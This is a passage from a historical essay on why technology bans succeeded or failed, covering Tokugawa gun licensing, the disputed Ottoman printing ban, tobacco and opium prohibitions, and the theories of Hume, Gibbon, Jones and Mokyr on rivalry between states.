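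The lords armed themselves with guns, as the argument about rivalry would predict, since a lord who refused them on principle would probably have soon lost his position. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, gives figures for the Date family of Sendai. In 1592 the family raised 100 gunners, 100 spearmen and 50 archers for the invasion of Korea. For the campaign of 1600 that decided who would rule Japan, it raised 1,200 gunners, 850 spearmen, 420 horsemen and only 200 archers.

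The Tokugawa family won that war and ruled as shoguns, or military governors, from 1603 to 1867. The most famous account of what happened next is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), in which Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and did without them for more than two hundred years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin thought that the warrior class disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman, that foreigners already considered Japan too strong to invade, and that the Japanese had come to despise the Western ideas that arrived with guns. He had served in the Korean War and hoped the story would encourage people who wanted to control nuclear weapons.

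Japanese historians rejected Perrin's book, but their work had little effect on readers of English. Enomoto (2018) shows in *Giving Up the Gun?* that writers on arms control kept repeating his account, as did both sides of the American debate over gun laws. The archival records she cites show that villagers in part of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, so ownership was rising when, according to Perrin, Japan was giving up guns. They also show that in the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than a thousand guns and the warriors had two hundred. In a group of mountain villages with 955 households, people owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

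Villagers wanted the guns for hunting and to keep boar and deer off their crops. The authorities mostly accepted this, even in Karatsu after the great uprising of 1637–38. The lord of Karatsu took 324 firearms from the surviving rebels in his lands. The shogunate dismissed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and his successor gave the guns back in 1639.

The "sword hunt" of 1588, often cited as the start of Japanese gun control, was also narrow in practice. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was then unifying the country, ordered farmers to surrender swords, bows, spears and firearms. His officials focused on swords because wearing two of them marked a man as a warrior, and Hideyoshi wanted to separate warriors from farmers.

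### Licences, peace and the decline of gunmaking

The Japanese kept their guns, but the shogunate controlled them. In 1607 it made Nagahama, a gunsmithing town near Kyoto, the only authorised centre for making guns and powder. It later paid the smiths there a stipend whether or not they produced anything, so that they would not need to sell in secret. From 1661 it required licences for hunters in the region around Edo (now Tokyo), and in the 1680s it extended the controls to the rest of the country. Villages handled much of the daily administration, keeping the registers and sometimes refusing permission. One man was refused because his neighbours thought him too selfish to be trusted with a gun.

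The controls could be severe. Galindo García reports that officials surveying 1,040 guns in Matsumoto registered 540 and confiscated 500. In Kishū they registered about 7,000 and confiscated 8,013. Enomoto is right that guns were common, but officials confiscated about half of the guns they found in these two places, so they were restricting ownership as well as recording it. People still made and sold unregistered guns. When officials searched for these "hidden guns" in the early nineteenth century, they promised not to punish owners who registered them.

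Historians still disagree about whether policy or peace did more to shrink the industry. *Guns as Status Symbols*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), mentions both the fall in demand for weapons once the wars ended and the shogunate's restrictions on unauthorised manufacture. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy quotes Astroth in Perrin's defence. Astroth thinks the shogunate wound the industry down on purpose. He argues that the government had no need to make guns for itself once the regional lords could not get them.

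The timing partly supports Astroth. The last major campaign ended in 1615, yet gunsmiths in the port of Sakai produced 3,883 guns in 1653, after almost forty years of near-unbroken peace. Output collapsed after the government tightened its rules from 1657 onwards and again in the 1680s. By about 1700 Sakai was making some five hundred guns a year, or fewer than fifty by another figure that Galindo García gives. But part of the business had moved to rural smiths, who took customers from Sakai because its gunsmiths needed official approval for each sale. Output therefore fell less in Japan as a whole than in Sakai.

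Japanese guns did, however, stop improving. The Japanese had known of the flintlock, which fires without a burning cord, since 1643, and a Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721. It remained a curiosity, apparently without any need for a ban. Farmers needed guns only to scare boar, and they often inherited an old one together with its licence. Among the elite, guns became objects of display, and *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) traces their move from the battlefield into the pageantry of the Tokugawa court.

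Japan's history with guns is the best evidence from any of the three countries that rivalry matters. The same society adopted guns very quickly while it was divided and barely changed them for two centuries once it was united. But unification brought peace and strong government at the same time, so the comparison cannot show how much of the stagnation was due to official restraint.

The shogunate was also less unified than an empire like Ming China. More than two hundred lords kept their own lands and soldiers, and some of them had fought against the Tokugawa in 1600. The shogun made them spend alternate years in Edo, kept their wives and heirs there as hostages, and had travellers searched for smuggled guns at checkpoints on the roads into the city. His policy worked much like arms control among rivals, with one party strong enough to police the others.

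### The Ottoman ban that may never have existed

The surviving sources do not support the usual account of an Ottoman ban on printing, Schwartz writes in a passage from *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). In that account, Sultan Bayezid II outlawed printing in 1485, Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and Muslims in the Ottoman Empire printed nothing until 1727. Schwartz concluded that the story began as a rumour in early modern Europe, that Ottomans adopted it in the nineteenth century, and that twentieth-century historians made it standard. In her view, Europeans who thought the Ottomans inadequate used the story of a ban to explain why Ottomans did not print.

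Her finding doesn't prove that no sultan ever issued such an order, but it does mean that nobody should use the ban as evidence of what empires could do until somebody finds the order. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) reproduces an early European remark that describes reluctance and mentions no decree. The European writer claimed that the Ottomans believed their scriptures would cease to be scriptures if printed, and that public clocks would weaken the authority of muezzins. Pearse also reports the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that one supposed reference to a general ban concerned only non-Muslims who printed in the language of the ruling Muslims, but leaves open whether Ghobrial is right.

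Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Ottoman Istanbul by the early 1500s, and Christian presses followed. The thesis *Early Muslim Printing* says that Muslims could not print religious texts in Arabic script until after 1800. If so, the restriction covered only one kind of book in one script.

The events of 1727 are even harder to reconcile with the old story. Sultan Ahmed III authorised a press run by İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, and issued a decree listing as many as ten benefits of printing and predicting that books would become numerous. Books did not become numerous, and the press closed in the 1740s. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in Turkish and Arabic to the following century. If a ban had been the main obstacle, the sultan's open encouragement should have produced results faster.

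Readers' tastes may have mattered more. *Early Muslim Printing* stresses that Muslims valued beautiful handwriting and that lithography, invented in the 1790s, could reproduce a handwritten page, unlike movable type.

The Ottoman Empire would be a poor test of the argument even if the decrees against printing were found. It had strong neighbours in the Habsburg lands, Venice and Persia, and its sultans adopted cannon and muskets quickly because they had to fight them. Printing gave those neighbours no advantage that a sultan would have noticed in war.

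Other tales of imperial suppression rest on equally weak evidence. Mokyr repeats one in which the Roman emperor Tiberius, who had interests in glassmaking, had the inventor of unbreakable glass strangled. Pliny the Elder recorded a version within a few decades of Tiberius's death and remarked that the story was better known than reliable.

### Tobacco and opium

Tokugawa Japan, the Ottoman Empire and Ming China all tried and failed to ban tobacco. The shogunate issued prohibitions from 1609 onwards, but farmers kept planting it. Sultan Murad IV made smoking a capital offence in 1633 and had people executed for it, but within a couple of generations his successors were taxing the trade instead. The last Ming emperor threatened tobacco sellers in Beijing with beheading in the late 1630s but dropped the policy within a few years, partly because his soldiers smoked.

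These were bans on a habit-forming product that anyone with a garden could grow. They show that a ruler with no near rival, and with the power to impose the death penalty, could still fail to enforce a simple order. Enforcement seems to have depended a good deal on what was banned. Officials could break up a fleet of huge ships within a year or two because the state owned them and everyone could see them. Guns were harder to track, but villages could count them. Fishing boats and tobacco plants were too numerous and too easy to hide for officials to control.

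The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644, had the same trouble with opium. The Yongzheng emperor banned its sale for smoking in 1729, when foreign ships were bringing in perhaps two hundred chests a year. Later emperors also banned its import. By the late 1830s smugglers were landing about 40,000 chests a year, and Chinese officials and merchants were sharing in the profits. The supply came mostly from British India, so this ban, unlike the ones on tobacco, failed partly because of another state. But the trade also relied on many people in China to handle the opium after it left the ships.

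Mokyr cites Qing China as a case where a strong government "suffocated all innovation", though he does not identify a particular ban. He also argues that centralised bureaucracies breed conformity, because officials follow routine and distrust anyone who departs from it. If he is right, unity could have slowed Chinese technology considerably by holding techniques back without forbidding them, and the historical record would contain few decrees against them.

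### How outsiders ended the Chinese and Japanese policies

In 1839 the Qing commissioner Lin Zexu seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium at Canton, the one port where the court allowed Western merchants to trade. It was the dynasty's most serious attempt yet to enforce its ban on opium. Britain responded by sending a fleet that included iron steamships. In the treaty of 1842 the court had to open five ports and cede Hong Kong, and in 1858 it legalised opium imports. Kung and Ma connect the Ming sea ban to the Opium Wars, which forced China to give up its long-held principle of self-sufficiency.

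Restraint on technology is less clearly linked to defeat. The Ming limits on ships' masts had nothing to do with steam engines, which almost no country had in 1800. Britain also conquered India, where rival states had competed and bought modern guns. A country could therefore fall behind without having banned anything, so China's defeat is weak evidence that suppressing inventions lost it the war.

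The link between foreign competition and the repeal of a ban is easier to see in Japan. In 1635 the shogunate forbade the lords to build large ships, although it soon exempted merchant vessels. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy sailed into the bay below Edo with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within months the shogunate lifted the shipbuilding ban, which had lasted 218 years. Like Frederick II's edict on the ribbon loom, this was a ban on production that a ruler repealed because foreigners had gone ahead with the technology.

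The scholar Sakuma Shōzan reported in 1842 that Edo's coastal defences were inadequate, and in 1845 Fujita Tōko recommended a temporary opening to trade so that Japan could arm itself and escape China's fate. The government did little until Perry arrived. The lords then rushed to buy foreign guns, and the shogunate had to let them because it was too weak to rearm the country by itself. This ended the control over the lords' weapons that Tokugawa rule had depended on for two and a half centuries. In 1868 an alliance led by Satsuma and Chōshū, two of the domains that had opposed the Tokugawa in 1600, overthrew the shogunate.

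Europeans had been in these waters for more than three hundred years by then, but earlier they had been weaker. Ming ships drove off a Portuguese squadron near Canton in 1521. The Tokugawa expelled the Portuguese in 1639, and when a delegation came from Macao the next year to ask for trade, the shogunate executed most of its members and suffered no reprisal. A ruler who could treat Europeans this way had little reason to worry about foreign gunsmiths or shipyards.

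China and Japan were each unified, or nearly so, only within their own region. Their rulers could safely restrict technology as long as states without such restrictions were too weak or too far away to take advantage. In Japan, this lasted about two centuries. Better enforcement at home would not have made it last longer, because Britain and the United States were building steamships.

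## The rivalry of states as an explanation, from Hume to Jones

More than a century before Perry's steamships reached Japan, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that learning does best among rival states. Other writers added to the idea over the next two hundred years, and in 1981 Eric Jones combined most of their arguments into a single account of Europe's rise. Nearly all of these writers wanted to explain learning, liberty or wealth, not technology bans.

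### Hume on power and authority

In *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), Hume wrote that nothing favours learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". He thought it obvious that such states would try to outdo one another. He was more interested in how small territories limit both the power of rulers and the authority of famous teachers.

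On power, he argued that people in a small state soon hear of any act of oppression and grow angry about it together. In a large state, the ruler can oppress a distant province without the rest noticing, and people in each province are afraid to rebel because they do not know what the others will do.

He argued that rival nations are too jealous to accept opinions on one another's authority. The French had embraced Descartes's philosophy, but foreigners soon found its weak points, and Newton's severest critics were foreigners too. China, by contrast, had one language, one law and one set of manners. The teaching of Confucius spread easily throughout the empire, and later generations did not dare to dispute it.

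Hume's examples show the value of neighbours who reject things, while the argument about bans depends on neighbours who accept what another country has forbidden. Both are possible because one country's judgements do not bind another. But Hume applied this principle only to ideas and taste, and his passage on neighbouring states does not mention anyone moving abroad.

Hume also thought that political division was sometimes not enough. Medieval Europe had many rulers, yet he called the Catholic Church "really one large state within itself" and blamed it for leaving the schools with no philosophy except Aristotle's. If he was right, an institution that spans many polities can enforce a rule that none of them could enforce alone, so coordinated restraint would not always require an empire. But he probably exaggerated the Church's control. Church authorities in Paris banned lectures on Aristotle's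 natural philosophy in the early thirteenth century, and in 1229 the new university at Toulouse advertised that students could hear lectures on the forbidden books there.

### Montesquieu and Gibbon on law, money and flight

Hume traced Europe's political divisions to its seas, rivers and mountains. Montesquieu gave a similar explanation in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), arguing that Asia's large plains suited large empires, whereas Europe's terrain produced states of moderate size. He thought such states had to govern by law, or they would decay and fall prey to their neighbours. He combined this with claims about climate that are no longer credible, such as that great heat makes people cowardly and therefore easy to enslave.

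Montesquieu also saw that people could move money beyond a ruler's reach. The philosopher Céline Spector draws attention to his account of the bill of exchange, a written order to pay a sum in another place. Montesquieu believed that such bills had let persecuted Jews protect their wealth from violent princes. He also repeated a legend, now discredited, that Jews had invented them. A merchant with credit in several cities could leave more easily than a weaver who depended on a workshop. The threat of people leaving was therefore more immediate for a ruler who confiscated money than for one who outlawed a machine.

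In *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), Edward Gibbon wrote that a Roman who had displeased the emperor could not hope to cross the vast territory around him before somebody caught him and sent him back. Even beyond the frontier, Gibbon added, dependent kings would gladly hand over a fugitive in return for Rome's protection. Escape therefore requires both a border and a ruler on the other side who prefers the newcomer to the goodwill of the ruler he fled. Governments can close the route by agreeing to return one another's fugitives.

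Gibbon returned to the subject in *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*. He published the essay in 1781 but said he had written it before 1774, a claim Ghosh (2012) defends in *Gibbon Observed*. Gibbon counted twelve kingdoms, three republics and various smaller independent states in the Europe of his day. He thought that fear and shame before their neighbours restrained Europe's tyrants, and that competition among "so many active rivals" sped up progress in knowledge and industry.

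He also argued that Europe depended less on luck than Rome had. The happiness of a hundred million Romans had depended on one or two men, who might be children. With many thrones, Europe could expect at least a few able rulers at any time. This comes close to the modern argument about bans, since a foolish ruler's mistakes, including his prohibitions, would hurt only part of the continent.

Gibbon played down the harm done by this rivalry. He called Europe's wars "temperate and undecisive contests" that kept its armies in practice. But he conceded that the preparations for a siege could have founded and maintained a flourishing colony, and in a note he listed the supplies for the siege of Turin, including 140 cannon and 110,000 cannonballs. Eleven years after the essay appeared, France went to war with its neighbours, and the fighting that followed was severe and, for many of the smaller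 states, decisive.

### Weber and Baechler

The German sociologist Max Weber based the argument on capital rather than liberty. In lectures that his students published after his death in 1920, he said that European states had to compete for mobile capital, and that its owners could dictate the terms on which they would help a state to power. The French sociologist Jean Baechler, whom Koyama places in the line of writers from Montesquieu to Scheidel, went further in *The Origins of Capitalism* (1975) and traced capitalism to political anarchy within a shared civilisation, in which merchants traded across all of western Europe but no single government ruled it.

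In *Divided We Stand, United We Fall*, Karayalcin (2005) uses the name "Hume-Weber-Jones mechanism" for the idea that rulers treat people better when they must compete for taxpayers. The name suits Weber and Jones better than Hume, whose essay is mainly about the spread of ideas and the abuse of power. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu came closer to the idea when writing about bills of exchange, as did Gibbon when writing about fugitives.

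### Jones on why Europe stayed divided

Jones wanted to explain why Europe, long a backward part of Eurasia, was the first to develop modern states and economies. In *The European Miracle*, he attributed this to the way Europe's natural environment and politics affected each other. Good farmland lay in scattered patches, which he called core areas, separated by mountains, forest or marsh. A core area could feed a state and pay for its army, but none was rich enough to dominate the rest. Navigable rivers and a long coastline let goods, money and skilled people move between core areas. Jones thus added the distribution of taxable land to the barriers Hume had noticed.

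Europe had about 1,000 polities in the fourteenth century, 500 at the start of the sixteenth and 25 by 1900, according to notes on Jones's book in a blog review, *European miracle* (2009). Diamond counts some 2,000 in the Renaissance, four times Jones's figure of 500, which shows how much such counts depend on what qualifies as a polity.

The fall from 500 to 25 is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the argument about bans. If each border gave a forbidden technique another refuge, bans should have been weakest around 1500 and grown stronger as borders disappeared. Instead, many of the best-known bans ended in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Jones's chapter *Nation-states* suggests a reason. By the late seventeenth century, most of Europe had centralised states, which were extending markets for their own political ends. A government that wanted a national market had cause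 to override a town's restrictions and could do so by decree, while a rival town could only set an example that others might be tempted to follow. On this reading, Europe benefited from having fewer, stronger states as long as none took over the rest.

Geography alone may not have kept Europe divided. Koyama argues that division reinforced itself over time, and that by the early modern period other powers joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate Europe, whether the Habsburgs, Louis XIV or Napoleon. Rival states could evidently coordinate when they all saw the same danger, but a war against a visible enemy is easier to organise than a lasting agreement to forgo a useful technique.

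### How rulers competed for people and wealth

Jones thought European rulers gradually learned to offer something in return for taxes. By keeping order and settling disputes, a king could attract and retain the people who paid him most. In a passage from 2002 that Karayalcin quotes, Jones wrote that Europeans whom a ruler overtaxed or threatened could "slip away over a frontier into a more tolerant country". He said these rulers offered little and would probably have offered less if their core areas had been larger and richer. He did not think they were kinder than Asian rulers.

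He contrasted this with empires such as Qing China, which he called a "revenue pump". He estimated that the Chinese gave 24 per cent of the national product to 2 per cent of the population and received no important services in return except defence, irrigation and flood control. For each unit the government spent on civil purposes, it spent 25 on the military and 7 on the court.

That picture is too harsh as a general account of empires. Karayalcin points out that Ottoman and Mughal rulers also built irrigation works, maintained roads and tried to provide working courts. He adds that while the Ottoman state was small and expanding, its taxes were generally lower than those of the neighbours it went on to conquer, and that taxes in Mughal India rose during the seventeenth century from the level the emperor Akbar had set. Competition seems to have restrained these rulers until they had beaten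 their competitors, which fits Jones's theory better than its caricature of Asia does.

People who moved between European states took their skills with them. Jones thought England gained in particular from successive waves of immigrants, who brought capital as well as knowledge. The Protestant refugees who started Basel's ribbon trade fit this account, and so do the Huguenot cotton printers who left France. Rulers also had reason to hire foreign craftsmen or, like Augustus the Strong in Saxony, to imprison a promising one. Other states soon copied a useful technique because craftsmen could travel and rulers could not risk falling behind.

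The Huguenots' case also weakens the claim that exit restrained rulers. Louis XIV outlawed their worship despite the prospect of losing skilled subjects, and France did not reverse the policy when they fled. Their departure still strengthened his neighbours, so exit could spread a technique even when it did not change a ruler's mind.

### The costs of division

Jones accepted that the state system had drawbacks, above all war. Armies consumed much of the tax rulers raised, and borders divided markets. He considered the divided markets tolerable because Europeans shared enough culture, and traded enough across borders, to keep many of the advantages of scale.

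He argued that other regions had suffered worse from war than Europe. He estimated that China lost about a third of its population in the Mongol conquest, and he thought Europeans had long tried to limit the violence of their wars. He also believed that European disasters tended to kill people but leave buildings and equipment standing, so survivors inherited more capital per head. This may be a reasonable explanation of growth, but it is a weak defence of the system given the deaths involved.

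### What each mechanism implies for bans

Jones's account of the state system contains three mechanisms: exit, military pressure, and the replacement of one decision by many independent ones. He did not set them out as a numbered theory, and the web profile *Eric Jones (1936-)* even describes him as leading readers through a maze of competing views without settling on one. The three mechanisms have quite different implications for technology bans.

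The option to leave works best against a ruler who takes too much, because the people he robs are the ones who want to leave. A technology ban usually divides the taxpayers, as the ribbon loom divided Basel's weavers and merchants. A council afraid of losing revenue has to judge which group pays more and which is more likely to leave. Basel's merchants could offer to pay a new tax, but in a town where the guild paid more, or where its members could credibly threaten to move, the same fear could have led to a ban.

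Military pressure can end a ban on a weapon quickly. Japan's warring lords adopted guns within a few years of first seeing them. A ban on a civilian machine does military harm only through lost trade and revenue, which takes much longer. When Frederick II of Prussia finally allowed the ribbon loom, he cited the price of foreign ribbon, not a military threat.

The third mechanism is the most relevant to bans, and it doesn't depend on emigration or fighting. Jones saw the state system as a kind of insurance against stagnation, because a technique suppressed by one ruler could continue in other states. In an empire, the same decision would have applied almost everywhere.

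Suppose each ruler has a 90 per cent chance of banning a machine and decides independently. With three rulers, the chance that all of them ban it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. With 25 rulers it falls to about 7 per cent, and with 500 it is practically zero. But if they all follow the same advice, the chance stays at 90 per cent however many rulers there are.

European rulers fell somewhere in between. Having many polities made little difference where the same interest group was strong in every town, as the master printers may have been.

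This mechanism explains why a town that banned the machine could not keep it out of the rest of Europe, since one ruler elsewhere who allowed it was enough. Even at its strongest, the mechanism does not predict that the ban will fail in the town itself. Explaining why the town gave way requires exit or the losses that rivals inflict, and both were slow and uncertain.

### Diamond and Landes

Diamond's version centres on the third mechanism. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), he recounts how Columbus sought backing from the duke of Anjou, then the king of Portugal, then two Spanish noblemen, and finally Ferdinand and Isabella, who refused him once before they agreed. Diamond argues that if any of the first few had ruled all of Europe, its colonisation of the Americas might never have begun. He contrasts Europe with China, where a single court could end the treasure voyages. Like Hume, he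 explains the difference by geography, and he emphasises Europe's large peninsulas and islands.

The story of Columbus shows why many decision-makers can be better than one, but it is only indirect evidence about bans, because no ruler had forbidden him to sail west. He was looking for money, and part of his search took place inside a single kingdom, since the two noblemen were subjects of the Castilian crown. A large state with several independent sources of money could have given him some of the same chances.

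In *The Wealth and Poverty of Nations* (1998), the economic historian David Landes agreed that rivalry between states and people's ability to leave had restrained Europe's rulers. But he gave more weight to culture, including attitudes to work, curiosity and private enterprise. Karayalcin classes his account as the theory that "Culture Makes Almost All the Difference".

Landes's emphasis on attitudes to invention weakens the argument that political division made bans fail. If those attitudes were decisive, a divided region without them might have banned the same machines everywhere, and a unified empire that had them might have left its inventors alone. His emphasis also raises the question of where the attitudes came from. Hume would have said that political division had produced the habit of doubting authority.

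### Jones's second thoughts

In *Growth Recurring* (1988), Jones no longer treated Europe as the only case to explain. He distinguished extensive growth, in which total output rises, from intensive growth, in which output per person rises, and found intensive growth in Song China (960–1279) and Tokugawa Japan as well as in Europe. Bentley, in *The European Miracle, Growth Recurring*, summarises the new position as a belief that intensive growth comes naturally when political authorities do not suffocate it. Jones now wanted to know what had stopped growth elsewhere, and he treated a state system as one of several ways to keep rulers from stopping it.

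Neither Asian case fits a simple contrast between divided Europe and unified Asia. The Song dynasty ruled most of China but repeatedly fought powerful rivals to the north, so its inventiveness could count in favour of Jones's original argument. Tokugawa Japan is harder to reconcile with that argument because, on Jones's account, the country's economy grew under a government that licensed guns and forbade its lords to build large ships.

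Jones did not withdraw the earlier book. He added an introduction to the second edition and an afterword to the third, which came out in 2003. In the introduction, he stated that economies are "politically embedded" and that this is decisive for how they perform. He also replied to people who thought that Europe had grown rich mainly by exploiting other continents, noting that trade with the rest of the world amounted to only about 7 per cent of Europe's product before 1800.

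### The charge of Eurocentrism

The geographer James Blaut made the harshest attack on the book. In *Eight Eurocentric Historians* (2000), he called it "the truly canonical work" of extreme Eurocentric world history. He argued that Jones had underplayed the wealth that Europeans took from the Americas. He also objected to the presumption, which he traced to Weber, that European civilisation was inherently more rational than those of Asia. In his view, this presumption led historians to overlook Asian progress.

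The 7 per cent figure only partly answers the point about the Americas, because a small share of total product can still include important goods, such as the silver with which Europeans paid for Asian textiles. Jones has a better defence on the presumption about rationality. John Hobson, a political scientist, replies that Blaut did not take *Growth Recurring* seriously enough, since Jones argued there that two Asian societies had achieved intensive growth before Europe industrialised. Bentley likewise credits Jones with avoiding the ethnocentrism of earlier theories of modernisation, because he did not present the West as a model others had to follow. Hobson and Bentley both rely mainly on the later book and leave the "revenue pump" of 1981 largely undefended.

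Much of Blaut's quarrel with Jones has no bearing on whether rivalry defeated bans. It matters where the argument relies on an empire having suppressed inventions. Writers who already expected this of Asian rulers had little reason to check whether a decree existed, as with the supposed Ottoman ban on printing. Europe also borrowed technology from Asia. The cotton printing that France outlawed and its neighbours quickly copied came from India, much of which was under Mughal rule at the time.

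## Mokyr on who resists new technology and why the resistance fails

Jones explained why a European ruler might hesitate to drive useful people away. Joel Mokyr began with the people who asked rulers for bans, and in a series of papers in the 1990s he worked out who opposes new techniques and when that opposition succeeds. Europe's political divisions matter much more in his later work, which is mostly about ideas rather than machines.

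### Why opponents go to the authorities

A better machine usually wins in an open market, because buyers want cheaper goods and rarely ask whose skill has become worthless. Mokyr's central principle in his 1992 paper on technological inertia is that people who stand to lose from a new technology almost always resist it outside the market. Opponents can use the law, through licensing, safety rules, tariffs or control over schools and research. They can also strike, burn workshops or attack people.

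Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, put the point formally. A society that must accept or reject a new technique can leave the choice to buyers and firms (M), give it to an authorised group (D) or hold a vote (V). The authorised group may be a parliament, a court, a dictator or even a violent mob. In practice the rule is a mixture:

G = αM + βD + (1 − α − β)V

Here α is the share of such decisions left to the market and β is the share given to the authorised group. Opponents who expect to lose in the market try to lower α, and then try to win in the forum that decides instead. A guild that gets the town council to rule on a loom has already taken the decision out of the market, whatever the council decides.

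Opponents prefer these other forums partly because they cannot block a technology in the market. A weaver can refuse to buy machine-made ribbon, but he cannot stop his neighbours from buying it. The winners could in theory compensate him, but Mokyr thinks they rarely do so directly, because it is hard to identify the losers and measure their losses.

Mokyr also remarks that supporters and opponents of a new technology would make different choices if they could form separate societies, but he says they cannot. A region of many small polities comes closer to such a separation than an empire does. Basel could allow the ribbon loom while Cologne banned it, though the two cities still competed for customers.

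### What decides whether opponents win

People resist a new technology harder when they have more to lose from it. A craftsman whose valuable skill has only one use will resist more fiercely than someone who can easily change jobs. Mokyr suggests that scribes' opposition to printing was short-lived partly because they could presumably find work as clerks.

Resistance also depends on how widely the gains and losses are spread. Suppose that each year a machine saves each of 1,000 buyers one florin and costs each of 50 weavers 15 florins. The buyers gain 1,000 florins and the weavers lose 750, so the town is better off overall. But most of the weavers will go to the town hall to protest their loss, while few buyers will go to defend a gain of one florin. Mokyr expects resistance to work best among people who live close together, belong to an old trade and have organised before, perhaps to demand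 higher wages or protection from imports.

British cases fit this only roughly. Mokyr thinks the power loom threatened handloom weavers as seriously as any group had ever been threatened, yet their riots in the 1820s did not slow its spread. He attributes their failure to the losers sometimes being more scattered than the winners. But farm labourers, scattered across many villages, rioted at about the same time and did slow the spread of threshing machines.

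The authorities' attitude is crucial in Mokyr's account because opponents of a new technology need the authorities to act, or at least to stand aside. That attitude can change quickly. Between 1780 and 1830, French policy went from weak conservatism under the old monarchy to aggressive support for new technology under Napoleon. Different levels of government may also disagree, as in eighteenth-century Russia and Spain, where special interests used local authorities to undo central government reforms.

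Mokyr does not think all resistance is harmful. Most new ideas fail, and trying every one would be ruinously expensive. *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (Mokyr 1997) gives the example of American aviation after the First World War, when constant redesign probably delayed a cheap standard aeroplane. In the 1992 paper, he accepts that people who are very averse to risk are not irrational. But he warns that established businesses sometimes use safety as an excuse. American meatpackers pushed for federal inspection laws in 1890 and 1891 to protect themselves from competition made possible by refrigerated railway cars.

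### Why Britain did better than France

Mokyr's explanation of Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution is hard to fit into the argument about rival states. He says Britain had plenty of resistance to new technology, but by then its government consistently sided with the innovators.

Opponents seem to have had more success in France. Powerful trade organisations called *compagnonnages* used sabotage and arson against the Hollander, a machine that beat rags into pulp for paper. Armourers resisted Honoré Blanc's attempt to make muskets from interchangeable parts. In 1789 a crowd of artisans destroyed the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, a hardware manufacturer in Saint-Étienne who was interested in mass production.

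Mokyr explains this difference by which side each government took at home. Foreign rivalry alone cannot explain it, since Britain and France had been fighting each other for generations and both governments were under pressure.

The two arguments can be partly reconciled. In his VoxEU column, Mokyr says that rivalry led governments to encourage innovation, from Peter the Great's reforms to the American panic over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. Napoleon's support for new technology while he was fighting much of Europe may be another example. Rivalry may therefore give a government a reason to side with innovators, while domestic politics determines how soon it does so and whether it can control the rioters.

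In the French cases, opponents held techniques back at home but could not stop them from doing better abroad. Mokyr suggests that interchangeable parts became known as the American System possibly because of the resistance in France. Some fifty years after Blanc, the French inventor Barthélemy Thimonnier met similar resistance to his sewing machine, and sewing machines went on to transform the clothing industry in the United States. The French opponents used violence, though, so these were not failed bans in the strict sense.

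### Cardwell's Law

Britain also lost its lead, going from workshop of the world to follower within two generations in the Victorian period, and Mokyr thinks resistance was partly to blame. Unions found ways to obstruct new methods, hostility to technology spread through the education system, and the government no longer protected innovators as it once had. He admits that calling resistance the main cause would be an exaggeration.

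Mokyr considers this kind of decline normal. The historian of technology Donald Cardwell observed that no nation stays technologically creative for long, and Mokyr named the pattern after him. In *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress* (1994), Mokyr tried to explain it with a simulation based on urn models. In a typical urn model, someone draws a coloured ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn next. Similarly, a political victory for the opponents of new technology can change institutions in ways that make their next victory more likely. Mokyr found that under fairly general conditions a single economy always ends up in permanent stagnation.

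When Mokyr simulated several competing economies, the law no longer held for the group, even if each economy would have stagnated on its own.

A group of countries can stay creative indefinitely only if competition changes what happens inside each country, either by preventing stagnation or by ending it. Having more countries, by itself, only delays the group's stagnation. Suppose each of five countries has a 1 per cent chance every year of stagnating for good, whatever the others do. On average, one country would stay creative for 100 years, and the last of the five would stagnate after about 228.

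The claim about bans depends on the same effect, since a rival's success has to make a country drop its resistance. Historical evidence is needed to show that this effect occurred, because a simulation can show only that it would be enough. Mokyr rightly claims only that his result is consistent with the observation that political competition may help technology.

Some of Mokyr's historical evidence supports the idea. He argues that free trade seriously weakened the opponents of new technology in Victorian Britain. In the 1997 paper, he adds that open economies seldom get stuck with inferior techniques because they face outside competition.

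Germany's experience with the car suggests the opposite. Blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors formed a coalition to slow its spread in the country where it was invented. By 1914, almost thirty years after Carl Benz patented his car, Germans made and owned far fewer cars than the French or the British. German manufacturers and generals could see what their neighbours were doing. Mokyr does not say how much of the gap was due to the coalition, but foreign competition had not closed it.

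### The market for ideas

Mokyr (2007), in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, compares thinkers to sellers because they try to persuade others to accept their ideas. Their main reward is reputation, which can lead to a university post or a place at court. The authorities can interfere by force, censoring books or punishing authors. Mokyr asks why force became less effective in Europe between about 1500 and 1750.

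Mokyr argues that the resistance failed because conservatives did not coordinate. Many rulers wanted to suppress new ideas, but they did not all attack the same ideas at the same time, and they often disliked one another. Pope Paul IV quarrelled with the Habsburgs, the leading Catholic dynasty, and denounced Cardinal Reginald Pole as a heretic while Pole was leading the Catholic reaction in England. Thinkers in trouble could usually find a protector, who might agree with them or only want to spite a rival.

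In 1723 the king of Prussia ordered the philosopher Christian Wolff to leave within forty-eight hours or be hanged. Wolff found a post in Marburg. In 1740 Frederick II, who later allowed the ribbon loom, invited him back.

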